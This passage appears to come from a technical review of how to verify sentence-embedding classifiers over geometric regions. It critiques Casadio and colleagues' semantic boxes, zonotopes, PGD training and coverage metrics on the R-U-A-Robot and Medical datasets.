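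The higher pass rates did not make the classifier more reliable either. With the S-GPT encoders, it recognised 87% of the original positive sentences but only 67% and 70% of the variants, about the same drop as before. So a cosine above 0.6 does not show that a variant stays on the correct side of the classifier's boundary.

Only 2,167 of the 17,309 word edits of negative R-U-A-Robot sentences (12.52%) pass, while the other three groups of word edits in the table all pass at rates above 99%. Casadio and colleagues do not explain the difference. The embedding space is hard to blame, because the two S-GPT encoders give nearly the same rates, 12.50% and 12.88%. It would also be strange if deleting or repeating one word moved a sentence further than a chatbot's rewrite does. The most likely cause is a fault in the data, such as variants paired with the wrong originals, so the figure should not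 count as evidence that negative sentences are less stable under small edits.

### Negation and word order

Typing errors can move a sentence's vector a long way without changing the meaning, and negation often barely moves the vector even though it reverses the meaning.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this on recent encoders and two older ones from the Sentence Transformers library. In one example, the original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and human raters gave its paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a similarity of 0.96. With the encoder BGE-base, the paraphrase had a cosine of 0.88 to the original, and a negated version of the original had a cosine of 0.96. The corresponding distances are 0.49 and 0.28, so any ball around the original that is large enough to contain the paraphrase also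 contains the negation. The negation was closer than the paraphrase for eight of the nine encoders in this example, and the two were tied for the ninth.

The full test used sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark, with human ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Cao automatically negated the first sentence of each pair and checked whether that sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. When the partner was dissimilar (rated below 0.2), the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases. When the partner was roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), the negation was closer in 51.57%. When the partner was a close paraphrase (above 0.8), the first sentence was closer to the paraphrase in only 77.25% of cases. The cosine between a sentence and its negation was at least 0.6 with every encoder.

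The effect is stronger in long sentences, because one word contributes little to the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, another sentence encoder, with two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

The pass rates above provide some evidence about all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Cao did not test. One of the six kinds of word edit adds or removes a negation, as in "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?". Of the 17,340 word edits of positive R-U-A-Robot sentences, 131 fail the threshold. Assuming each of the 2,890 sentences has one negation edit, more than 95% of the negation edits passed, even if all 131 failures were of this kind.

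For this dataset, insensitivity to negation is an advantage. Someone who asks whether the chatbot is "not a chatbot" is still asking about its identity, so the sentence and its negation belong in the same region. Casadio and colleagues left negation out for the medical queries because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the correct label ambiguous. When judging whether a review is favourable, a negated sentence would usually belong to the opposite class, so a single label for a region containing both versions would be wrong for one of them.

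*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how the word "not" affects vectors in the text half of a network that compares texts with images. Adding "not" to a concept moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length, and the direction of movement was fairly consistent across concepts, with a mean cosine of 0.62. If sentence encoders behave the same way, a classifier can learn to give this direction a large weight, but a region based on distance gives it no special weight. The region can therefore include both a sentence and its negation even when the classifier can tell them apart. The verifier would then find a counterexample although the classifier had made no mistake.

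Cao's remedy gives more weight to the coordinates that best separate paraphrases from negations, without retraining the encoder. This improved results on negation tests, but Cao recommends the weights only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on a sentence's topic. In a verification pipeline, such weights would stretch the space along the chosen coordinates, so a region of a given size would be less likely to include negated sentences.

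Word order causes a similar problem. "Is a person talking to a robot?" and "Is a robot talking to a person?" contain the same words but have different meanings. Parupudi's comparison includes PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with scrambled word order, where only some pairs are paraphrases. For the ten well-spread encoders, the average correlation between cosine and the correct label was 0.236 on PAWS, compared with 0.593 on ordinary question pairs from Quora. None of the other measures noticeably improved the PAWS result, so the problem lies in where the encoders place the sentences rather than in how the distance between them is measured.

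## Balls, boxes and tighter shapes around embedded sentences

A verifier needs a region with exact boundaries, so researchers must choose a shape to enclose the sentence vectors. The shapes differ mainly in how closely they fit them.

### Balls and cubes

An ε-ball around a sentence vector v contains every point x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε. It is a round ball under Euclidean distance and an ε-cube with sides of length 2ε under Chebyshev distance. The literature often calls both shapes ε-balls.

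In 30 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.05 touches every face of the cube with ε = 0.05 but fills only about two parts in 100 trillion of the cube's volume. Almost all the rest lies towards the corners. A proof for the ball therefore leaves nearly all of the cube unchecked, whereas a proof for the cube also covers the ball.

These shapes come from image classification. *VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a competition problem that consists of a classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, a robustness threshold ε and a time limit. A single ε suits images because all pixels share one brightness scale, but the coordinates of reduced sentence vectors differ in spread. Principal component analysis sorts them by variance, so a change of 0.05 is smaller relative to the spread of the first coordinate than to that of the thirtieth. There is also no reason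 to expect a rewording to move every coordinate by the same amount.

### Boxes, zonotopes and convex hulls

A box limits each coordinate xⱼ to its own range, aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ. An ε-cube is a box whose ranges all have the same width.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hull of x₁, …, x_p consists of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λ_p x_p in which the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. Every other convex shape around the same points contains the hull, so if the classifier misclassifies a point in the hull, no ball, box or zonotope around those points can pass verification either.

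A zonotope lies between these two in complexity. It has a centre c and generators g₁, …, g_p, which are vectors that can point in any direction. It contains every point c + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_p g_p with each λᵢ between −1 and 1. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram. A box is a zonotope whose generators run along the coordinate axes.

The table shows how much computation it takes to construct each shape, according to Casadio and colleagues, where m is the number of coordinates. O(m) means the computation grows at most in proportion to m.

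| Shape | What defines it | Construction cost | Verifiers used with it in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Two bounds per coordinate | O(m) | αβ-CROWN, Marabou, ERAN, CORA |
| Zonotope | A centre and p generators | O(m·p) | CORA |
| Convex hull | p points | O(p^(m/2)) | None |

Of these complexities, only the hull's covers building the shape from the points themselves. The box's O(m) covers writing down the box once its bounds are known, but finding the bounds for p points requires reading all m·p of their coordinates. The zonotope's complexity applies once the generators are given, and choosing generators that fit a set of points tightly is a separate problem.

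Boxes also suit VNNLIB, the competition format in which the repository of the *safeNLP* benchmark stores its queries.

### Wasted space in a box

A box contains a lot of empty space when coordinates rise and fall together. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1.2) and (2, 2) lie almost on a diagonal line. The smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes runs from 0 to 2 in both coordinates and has an area of 4. It includes the corners (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are far from all three points.

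Turning the axes by 45° gives one coordinate for position along the diagonal, (x + y)/√2, and another for position across it, (y − x)/√2. The points run from 0 to 2.83 along the diagonal but only from 0 to 0.14 across it, so the new box has an area of 0.40. The convex hull is the triangle between the points, with an area of 0.20. A zonotope can't have a smaller area than the turned box here. It must be symmetric about its centre, so it can't match the triangle exactly, and a parallelogram built on two of the triangle's sides also has an area of 0.40.

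The wasted volume multiplies with each added dimension. If 30 coordinates formed 15 pairs, each as strongly correlated as this one, the upright box would have 10¹⁵ times the volume of the turned box.

Casadio and colleagues call the convex hull the ideal shape and reject it only because it takes too much computation. For seven points with 30 coordinates each, the formula for the number of steps gives 7¹⁵, or about 5 trillion. But that formula is for finding all the faces of a hull around many points. Seven points in 30 dimensions form the six-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, which the list of points already describes completely.

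The bigger problem with such a hull is that it is flat. Three points in a room define a triangle with no thickness, and a fourth point will almost never lie in it. Likewise, the hull of seven sentence vectors has no thickness in 24 of the 30 dimensions, so the vector of a new wording would almost certainly fall outside it. Casadio and colleagues saw a similar effect with fast methods that approximate a hull from the inside, which produced regions containing almost no sentence vectors. Some of the box's extra space is therefore useful because it can contain the vectors of new wordings.

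### Building a semantic region

An ε-cube uses only one sentence vector and a number chosen in advance. A semantic region is a box whose ranges come from actual variants of the sentence. Casadio and colleagues build one for "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" as follows:

1. Generate one variant with each of the six word-level edits: the four already mentioned (deletion, repetition, swapping and negation) and two that change the verb's number ("you is") or its tense ("you were").
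2. Encode all seven sentences and reduce each vector to 30 coordinates.
3. Stack the vectors as the rows of a table with 7 rows and 30 columns.
4. Record the smallest and largest value in each column. These 60 numbers define the box.
5. Give the box the class of the original sentence, and repeat the process for the other positive training sentences.

If the first column held the values 0.21, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.17, the box would run from 0.17 to 0.24 in that coordinate. The box would be wider in coordinates that the edits change more. The original sentence's embedding need not be at the centre of the box.

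The seven points lie in a flat, six-dimensional slice of the space, but the box around them normally has some width in all 30 coordinates, because a slanted slice extends at least a little along every axis. The box around the diagonal points had wasted space for the same reason.

Casadio and colleagues build other semantic regions from typing errors, or from rewordings by Polyjuice, a text generator made by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on pairs of related sentences. They use Polyjuice only for the medical queries and the word-level boxes only for R-U-A-Robot.

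The variant counts suggested that the study used 2,890 of the 3,400 positive R-U-A-Robot sentences, and the volumes are consistent with this. The total volume of the word-variant boxes is 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷, which is 2,890 times the average of 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰. The ratio of total to average volume is the same for the ε-cubes.

### Rotating the data

Casadio and colleagues rotate the data before drawing boxes, to reduce the empty space that correlated coordinates leave inside them. They put the sentence vectors in the rows of a matrix X and apply singular value decomposition, which factors X as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions, ordered by how far the data extend along them. Replacing X with XV makes these directions the coordinate axes. The classifier trains on the rotated vectors, so the verifier still receives an axis-aligned box.

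The method does not guarantee the tightest possible box, which is its stated aim. For the three diagonal points, it turns the axes by 46.2° and gives a box with an area of 0.48 instead of 0.40. This is partly because it measures how far the data extend from the origin rather than from their mean. Subtracting the mean first would reduce the area to 0.41.

The rotation's effect in practice depends on which vectors it is fitted to. A separate rotation for each sentence would give every word-variant box zero volume, because seven vectors span at most seven directions and would all have the value 0 in the other 23 coordinates after the rotation. The average volume is above zero, so the rotation must come from a larger set of sentences. The ANTONIO paper by Casadio and colleagues supports this, since it describes the tool as first rotating and reducing the embedded sentences and then drawing one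 box per original sentence. The 2024 paper refers to aligning the boxes with the sentences of the desired class, which suggests a fit to the positive sentences, but neither paper specifies the exact set.

A rotation fitted to thousands of sentences aligns the axes with the differences between questions. A question and its misspellings may differ in other directions, so the axes may not suit an individual semantic region.

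It is also unclear what the rotation adds to principal component analysis, which already chooses axes along the directions of greatest variance. The ANTONIO paper describes the rotation first and the reduction last. In that order, the rotation does not change the final coordinates, except possibly their signs, because the directions of greatest variance rotate with the data.

In the reverse order, a second rotation fitted to the same centred data would also change nothing, because the data would already be aligned with the axes. A rotation fitted to the positive sentences alone could make a difference, because their coordinates may still be correlated after a reduction fitted to both classes. Every box in the 2024 study is rotated, so the study has no unrotated boxes to compare them with.

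### Shrinking and clustering

A box around the whole positive class will also contain some negative sentences. Casadio and colleagues exclude them by shrinking the box, checking each negative sentence in turn. If its vector lies inside the current box, the procedure finds the nearer of the two faces in each coordinate and counts how many positive sentences the box would lose if that face moved inwards just past the vector. It then moves the face that would exclude the fewest positive sentences.

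Suppose the positive sentences are at (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 4), (4, 1) and (4, 3), and a negative one is at (3, 3.5). The box runs from 0 to 4 in both coordinates. Moving the right face to just below 3 would exclude two positive sentences, while moving the top face to just below 3.5 would exclude only the one at (2, 4), so the procedure lowers the top face. It makes these choices one at a time, so the final box can depend on the order in which it checks the negative sentences.

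Moving a single face is fast and keeps many positive sentences, but it makes verification very difficult. The face stops at a distance of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, from the excluded sentence. In double-precision arithmetic, adding this distance to a coordinate of 0.1 does not change the coordinate, so the face would pass through the sentence's vector.

Even with exact arithmetic, the last sentence the procedure excludes lies almost on the surface of the final box. The classifier's scores change continuously, so if it correctly assigns this sentence to the negative class, it will normally do the same for points just inside the box, and the claim that the whole box is positive will be false. In practice, a shrunk box can be verified only if the classifier gets that sentence wrong. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method might make large regions impossible to verify.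 Leaving a wider margin around each negative sentence would help, but it would also exclude more positive ones.

The alternative is to use several smaller boxes. K-means clustering starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Casadio and colleagues divide the positive sentences into 50, 100, 200 or 250 clusters and draw a box around each. For the 2,890 R-U-A-Robot sentences, the average box contains about 58 sentences with 50 clusters and about 12 with 250. The smaller boxes often exclude the negative sentences, but clustering cannot guarantee this, so Casadio and colleagues combine it with shrinking.

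Unlike a semantic region, a cluster can group different questions if their vectors are close together. It uses the class labels and the layout of the space, but no information about which edits preserve a sentence's meaning.

### What volume measures

Casadio and colleagues compare regions by volume, the product of the 30 side lengths. The cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of 0.1 and a volume of 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Such small numbers are hard to interpret, so the table also gives the side of a cube with the same volume, which is the 30th root of the volume. For a single box, this equals the geometric mean of its side lengths.

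| Region | Average volume, R-U-A-Robot | Equivalent side | Average volume, Medical | Equivalent side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole positive class, shrunk | 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.46 | 2.60 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.52 |
| 50 clusters | 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.29 | 6.56 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.34 |
| 100 clusters | 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.27 | 3.25 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.28 |
| 200 clusters | 3.31 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.22 | 4.67 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.24 |
| 250 clusters | 6.42 × 10⁻²² | 0.20 | 2.42 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.22 |
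| Polyjuice variants | – | – | 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.12 |
| Character variants | 1.54 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | 7.66 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.10 |
| Word variants | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | – | – |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 |
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 |

The shrunk box around the whole R-U-A-Robot class has 19 orders of magnitude more volume than the average word-variant box, but its equivalent side is only 4.6 times as long. In 30 dimensions, halving every side divides the volume by about a billion, so small differences in width look dramatic when reported as volumes.

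The same effect makes the word-variant boxes' coverage of the space look negligible, even though the boxes are fairly wide. An average one is about a seventh as wide as the box around all the R-U-A-Robot training sentences, but together they fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of that box's volume. (The study labels this figure as a percentage, but dividing the two volumes shows that it is a fraction.)

Volume also does not describe a box's shape. A box with one side of 1 and 29 sides of 0.01 has a volume of 10⁻⁵⁸, far below the 10⁻³⁰ of the cube with ε = 0.05. But it is ten times as long as the cube in one direction, and if the boundary between the classes crosses the box along that direction, the verifier will find a counterexample. How hard a proof is depends on how much the classifier's score can vary over the region, which volume does not measure.

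Another problem with averages is that the largest boxes dominate them. Casadio and colleagues compare word-variant boxes with ε = 0.05 cubes of similar average volume to separate the effect of a region's size from that of its shape. The cubes are all identical, but the word-variant boxes vary. If half of these boxes had an equivalent side of 0.05 and the other half 0.103, their average volume would still be 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, even though half of them would be only half as wide as the cubes. So most word-variant boxes could be smaller than the cubes, and easier to verify for that reason, even when the average volumes are equal. The median side length would give a better comparison.

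### Volumes from different encoders

Casadio and colleagues report that the S-GPT encoders produce boxes whose volumes are 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than those from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Spread evenly over 30 dimensions, this makes each side 54 to 68 times as long. This may be because S-GPT vectors are longer. The vectors of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 have length 1, and multiplying every vector by 60 would multiply every side of a box by 60 without changing how the sentences are arranged.

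The study does not give the lengths of the S-GPT vectors, but the box volumes imply that they are longer than 1. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, and neither rotation nor principal component analysis can increase that distance, so no box around such vectors can have a volume above 2³⁰, or about 10⁹. If S-GPT vectors also had length 1, the matching boxes from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would need volumes below 10⁻⁴³, equivalent to a side of 0.037. But the word-variant boxes already have an equivalent side of 0.10, and the boxes in the encoder comparison should be at least as large, since they enclose 16 variants per sentence instead of six. Scale therefore accounts for at least part of the gap, and could account for all of it if the S-GPT vectors have a length of about 60.

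Scale alone does not make a region harder to verify. If every vector becomes 60 times as long, dividing the classifier's first-layer weights by 60 gives exactly the same scores, and every proof carries over. Casadio and colleagues connect the lower proof rates of the S-GPT regions with their greater volume, but only the part of the volume difference that does not come from scale can explain the lower rates. Dividing each region's volume by the volume of the box around the whole dataset, embedded with the same encoder, would remove the effect of scale.

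### Boxes compared with zonotopes

Only one experiment in the study compares shapes directly. Casadio and colleagues added zonotopes to their comparison of the four verifiers on the Medical dataset, where the regions enclose Polyjuice variants, but ran only CORA on both shapes.

| Verifier | Shape | Regions proved |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
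| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

With CORA, zonotopes raised the share of proved regions by 26.63 percentage points. A tighter shape can help by excluding points that the classifier gets wrong, or by excluding harmless space over which the verifier's approximations become too loose.

The αβ-CROWN result shows that the second effect was important. If αβ-CROWN's proofs are sound, at most 11.59% of the boxes contain a misclassified point, so excluding such points can explain at most 11.59 percentage points of CORA's gain. The other 15 percentage points or more must come from regions where the box was already safe but CORA could not prove it.

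A complete verifier would therefore gain less from zonotopes. Casadio and colleagues expect that αβ-CROWN and Marabou would prove more regions if they supported zonotopes, but for αβ-CROWN the improvement cannot exceed 11.59 points. Changing the verifier made a larger difference than changing the shape, as αβ-CROWN proved 59 points more than CORA on the same rotated boxes.

Complete verifiers could take part in this comparison without any new features. A zonotope consists of the points c + Gλ, where the columns of G are the generators and each entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. If the classifier's first layer computes Wx + b, then substituting x = c + Gλ gives

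W(c + Gλ) + b = (WG)λ + (Wc + b).

This is an ordinary first layer whose input, λ, ranges over a box. The rest of the classifier, including its 128 ReLU units, stays the same. The number of inputs changes from 30 to the number of generators, which could make the problem easier or harder.

Casadio and colleagues also do not explain how they fitted the zonotopes or report how many new wordings fall inside them, so it is unclear how much coverage the tighter fit loses. A zonotope with fewer than 30 generators would be as flat as a convex hull of a few points, and would be easier to verify partly because it contained almost no other sentences.

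They also conclude from these results that rotating the boxes is effective. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it has no unrotated boxes for comparison. The high proof rates of αβ-CROWN and Marabou could just as well come from the precision of the verifiers, the training of the classifier or the small size of the regions.

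## How much can be proved, and how many unseen sentences it covers

A useful region must contain the vectors of new sentences, and a verifier must be able to prove that the classifier labels every point in it correctly. These aims conflict because a smaller region is easier to verify but contains fewer sentences. Casadio and colleagues measure each as a percentage and argue that papers on text verification should report both.

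### Verifiability and generalisability

Take regions S₁, …, S_l, where the classifier should assign class c_i to every point in S_i. Let v_i be 1 if the verifier proves this for S_i, and 0 otherwise. Verifiability is the share of regions that the verifier proves:

W = (v₁ + … + v_l) / l.

A counterexample, an "unknown" and a timeout all give v_i = 0.

Generalisability needs a set T of vectors from test sentences that belong to the right class. It is the share of these vectors that lie in at least one region:

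G = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |T|.

A sentence counts towards G even if it falls in a region drawn around a different sentence. The formula for G doesn't include the classifier or the verifier, so unproved regions count too. Suppose a verifier proves three of four regions, and of ten test sentences, two fall in the proved regions, five in the unproved one and three outside all four. Then W is 75% and G is 70%, but the guarantee applies to only 20% of the sentences.

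For T, Casadio and colleagues generate variants of the positive training sentences. They use the five character edits and six word edits on R-U-A-Robot, and add Polyjuice rewordings for Medical. This gives 144,500 test sentences for R-U-A-Robot, or 50 for each of 2,890 originals, and 11,209 for Medical, or about 11 for each of 989. (They describe applying each kind of edit four times, which would give 44 variants per R-U-A-Robot sentence and more than 40 per Medical sentence, so the exact recipe is unclear.)

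### Small cubes are easy to prove and nearly empty

The table shows both measures for ε-cubes and for the shrunk box around the whole positive class. ERAN produced the proofs for the baseline classifier.

| Regions | R-U-A-Robot: proved | R-U-A-Robot: variants held | Medical: proved | Medical: variants held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
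| Whole-class box | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

Enlarging the cubes can never make more of them provable, because a proof for a large cube also covers any smaller cube inside it. It can never remove a sentence from them either. The direction of the trade-off therefore follows from logic, but its size had to be measured, and it is large. The 989 small Medical cubes hold just 10 of the 11,209 variants. The small R-U-A-Robot cubes hold 2,821, or about one per cube. The corners of these small cubes lie only 0.027 from the centre, and few edits move a sentence's vector so little.

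Every cube contains the sentence at its centre, so a verifier cannot prove a cube around a sentence that the classifier gets wrong. The baseline classifier missed 8.7% of the positive R-U-A-Robot test sentences. If it missed a similar share of the training sentences, those errors would account for most of the 11.3% of small cubes that ERAN failed to prove.

The results for the larger cubes are low partly because ERAN's approximations are coarse. On the same cubes with ε = 0.05, Marabou proved 1.79% for R-U-A-Robot and 37.96% for Medical, so the trade-off on Medical is much milder than it appears from ERAN's 5%. Casadio and colleagues report results for only these two cube sizes, one ten times as wide as the other. An intermediate size, such as ε = 0.02, might offer a reasonable compromise.

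Even with the positive class divided into 50 to 250 clusters, ERAN proved at most 1.33% of the boxes for R-U-A-Robot (about one box) and 4.08% for Medical (about ten). Training the classifier to resist attacks inside such boxes raised the best Medical result to only 6%.

### Boxes around variants

In most cases, semantic regions, the boxes drawn around a sentence and its variants, have an average volume close to that of the cube with ε = 0.05. But the verifiers proved more of the semantic regions than of the cubes on the same baseline classifier.

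| Regions | R-U-A-Robot: ERAN | R-U-A-Robot: Marabou | Medical: ERAN | Medical: Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.79% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Character variants | 0.87% | 4.88% | 39.71% | 64.03% |
| Word variants | 1.80% | 11.69% | – | – |
| Polyjuice variants | – | – | 50.09% | 61.57% |

The word-variant boxes also contain more of the generated sentences than the cubes, 47.67% compared with 38.47%. Their coverage is within about three percentage points of that of the whole-class box, which no verifier proved. On Medical, the Polyjuice boxes contain 28.74% of the variants and the cubes 28.49%, a negligible difference of 28 sentences, although the average Polyjuice box has 200 times the cube's volume.

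Casadio and colleagues conclude that the precision of a region's shape matters as well as its size. A linear classifier shows how shape could have this effect. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, and take a box with centre m that extends r_j either way in coordinate j. The lowest score in the box is

f(m) − (|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …).

With two coordinates and weights of 3 and 1, moving within a square that extends 0.05 in each direction can lower the score by up to 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.20. A box that extends 0.025 in the first coordinate and 0.10 in the second has the same area, but the largest reduction is only 0.175. Swapping the two widths raises it to 0.325, which makes the box harder to prove than the square. A box is therefore easier to prove than a square of equal area if it is wide where the classifier's weights are small. Variants that keep a sentence's meaning should mostly move its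 vector in directions that have little effect on the classifier's score, which would make semantic regions easier to prove.

The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the average volumes do not show how many of the boxes are smaller than the cubes. The Polyjuice boxes are the best evidence for it. They are much larger than the cubes on average, and Marabou still proved 24 percentage points more of them, but a few huge boxes could produce that average. A better comparison would give each cube the same volume as one semantic region, or keep a region's side lengths and assign them to coordinates at random. If the original boxes were easier to prove than the shuffled ones, the directions of the variants would be the reason.

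### Adversarial training inside a box

Classifiers trained in the ordinary way fail on most of the R-U-A-Robot boxes, so Casadio and colleagues retrain them on the regions that they want to verify. Their method adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for the point in a region where the classifier does worst. Starting from a sentence vector, it repeats the step

x(t + 1) = proj_S[x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), y))].

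Here L is the loss, which is high when the classifier does badly on the correct class y. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each coordinate. Its sign gives the direction to move, and the step size γ sets how far. The projection proj_S moves the point back into the region S if the step took it outside. For a box, it replaces any coordinate outside its bounds with the nearest bound.

Standard PGD uses one step size for all coordinates, which works for a cube. In a box with sides of different lengths, the same step may cross most of a short side but very little of a long one. Casadio and colleagues therefore give each coordinate its own step size.

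Suppose a box runs from 0.17 to 0.24 in one coordinate and from 0.40 to 0.60 in another, and each step changes each coordinate by a quarter of its range, or 0.0175 and 0.05. The search starts at (0.21, 0.50), and the loss rises as the first coordinate increases and the second decreases. The first step leads to (0.2275, 0.45). The second would lead to (0.245, 0.40), but 0.245 is outside the box, so the projection changes it to 0.24, and the search reaches the corner (0.24, 0.40) after two steps.

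ANTONIO repeats this search for each input on every pass through the training data and adds the resulting points to the loss. This trains the classifier to handle the worst points found so far, but the search can miss worse ones, so a verifier still has to check the boxes after training.

Data augmentation, a simpler alternative, adds the variants themselves to the training data without searching the space between them. The table compares both methods using Marabou's proof rates. For Medical, the Polyjuice variants replace the word variants.

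| Training | R-U-A-Robot: word boxes | R-U-A-Robot: character boxes | Medical: Polyjuice boxes | Medical: character boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 4.88% | 61.57% | 64.03% |
| Augmentation, character variants | 13.90% | 8.49% | 49.65% | 37.05% |
| Augmentation, word or Polyjuice variants | 11.30% | 3.87% | 38.22% | 39.00% |
| PGD in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 41.93% | 21.99% | 66.22% | 79.32% |
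| PGD in character boxes | 41.93% | 30.41% | 76.58% | 77.59% |
| PGD in word or Polyjuice boxes | 45.12% | 25.82% | 82.24% | 81.94% |

Augmentation considerably lowers the proof rates on Medical. On R-U-A-Robot, adding character variants raises them slightly, so Casadio and colleagues go too far when they say that augmentation decreases verifiability. Augmentation probably does poorly because a proof must cover the whole box, including corners that combine the coordinates of different variants, and augmentation gives the classifier no examples there.

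### Does knowledge of meaning help?

Casadio and colleagues consider three explanations for why robust training works: the additional examples, the search for worst-case points, and the semantic regions. They conclude that the semantic regions matter most. Their results support this for some boxes but not in general.

On the R-U-A-Robot word boxes, training with PGD in word boxes raises the proof rate by 33.4 percentage points over ordinary training. Training with PGD in plain cubes, which use no information about meaning, raises it by 30.2 points, so the search for worst-case points accounts for about 90% of the improvement. On the dataset's character boxes, training in plain cubes achieves about two thirds of the improvement from training in character boxes.

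The Medical dataset supports their conclusion more strongly. Training in Polyjuice boxes raises the proof rate for those boxes by 20.7 points, while training in plain cubes raises it by 4.7. But the average Polyjuice box is also larger than the cube, so this classifier was trained on larger regions. A cube with ε of about 0.06 would match the average volume, and training in such cubes would show how much of the advantage comes from size. For the character boxes, which are closer to the cubes in size, training in plain cubes works slightly better than training in the character boxes themselves.

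The choice of verifier also changes which classifier ranks highest. With ERAN, the classifier trained in plain cubes has the highest proof rate on every type of Medical region. On the Polyjuice boxes, its rate is 59.76%, against 57.36% for the classifier trained in those boxes. Marabou's results are a better guide to robustness because Marabou is complete and proved far more boxes. It proved the Polyjuice-trained classifier safe on many boxes that ERAN's approximations could not handle.

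The results show that PGD works well inside regions of a suitable size, and that matching those regions to the expected variants often gives some further improvement. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that no single type of region is best in every case.

### More false alarms

A classifier that labels every input positive would pass every check on positive regions, so a higher proof rate may just mean that the classifier labels more queries positive. In the experiments above, test accuracy falls slightly, from 93.57% to 92.37% after training in word boxes, and from 94.49% to 93.49% on Medical after training in Polyjuice boxes.

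The effect is larger in a later experiment, where Casadio and colleagues draw each box around typing errors, word edits and Vicuna rewordings together. After PGD training in these boxes, the share of positive test sentences that the R-U-A-Robot classifier catches rises from 91.29% to 98.63%. On generated variants of the test sentences, it rises from 71.86% to 94.66%. But precision, the share of flagged queries that are positive, falls from 95.68% to 84.97%. If the test set has equal numbers of both classes, like the full dataset, the classifier now flags about 17% of harmless queries instead of 4%.

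With the larger S-GPT encoder, training raises the proof rate from 0.35% to 11.63%, but precision falls to 60.18%. By the same calculation, that classifier flags about two thirds of harmless queries. Part of the rise in the proof rate must therefore come from the classifier predicting the positive class more often in general. A chatbot that gave a fixed reply to every flagged query would be close to unusable with this classifier.

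### How new are the "unseen" sentences?

Casadio and colleagues' most encouraging result is the 47.67% coverage for word-variant boxes, which they attribute to verified regions. However, that figure includes every box, proved or not, and Marabou proved only 11.69% of them on the baseline classifier. The table gives a rough correction for the best-trained classifier of each type by multiplying coverage by the percentage of boxes proved. This assumes that proved boxes hold as many variants as the others.

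| Dataset | Regions used for training and proof | Proved | Variants in any region | Rough share in proved regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 18.46% | 38.47% | 7% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Word-variant boxes | 45.12% | 47.67% | 22% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 62.57% | 28.49% | 18% |
| Medical | Polyjuice boxes | 82.24% | 28.74% | 24% |

The real shares could be lower, because smaller boxes are easier to prove and hold fewer sentences. They could also be higher where boxes overlap, because a variant has to be in only one proved box to count. Semantic regions do best on both datasets, but they cover at most about a quarter of the variants.

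The test sentences also resemble the sentences that define the boxes. Six of the eleven kinds of edit in the R-U-A-Robot test set are the same word edits that Casadio and colleagues used to build the word-variant boxes. Some of these edits have only one possible result, such as changing "are" to "is" in "Are you a robot?", changing the tense, or adding "not". A test variant made this way is an exact copy of a sentence used to build the box, so it must lie inside the box.

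Other edits often produce copies too. "Are you a robot?" has four words, so a random deletion has a one-in-four chance of matching the deletion used for the box. The chance is also one in four for repeating a word and one in three for swapping neighbours. With four variants of each kind, about 15 of the 44 (35%) would be copies. Longer sentences would have fewer. Casadio and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates. If they kept the copies, these alone could explain the word-variant boxes' lead of nine percentage points over the cubes.

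In the later experiment with mixed variants, Casadio and colleagues count only the sentences inside proved boxes, which is the more useful measure. But the test set seems to consist of the same sentences that define the boxes. It contains 44,013 R-U-A-Robot variants and 15,530 Medical variants, the same numbers they generated to draw the boxes. The results for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are consistent with this.

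| Dataset | Training | Boxes proved | Variants in proved boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
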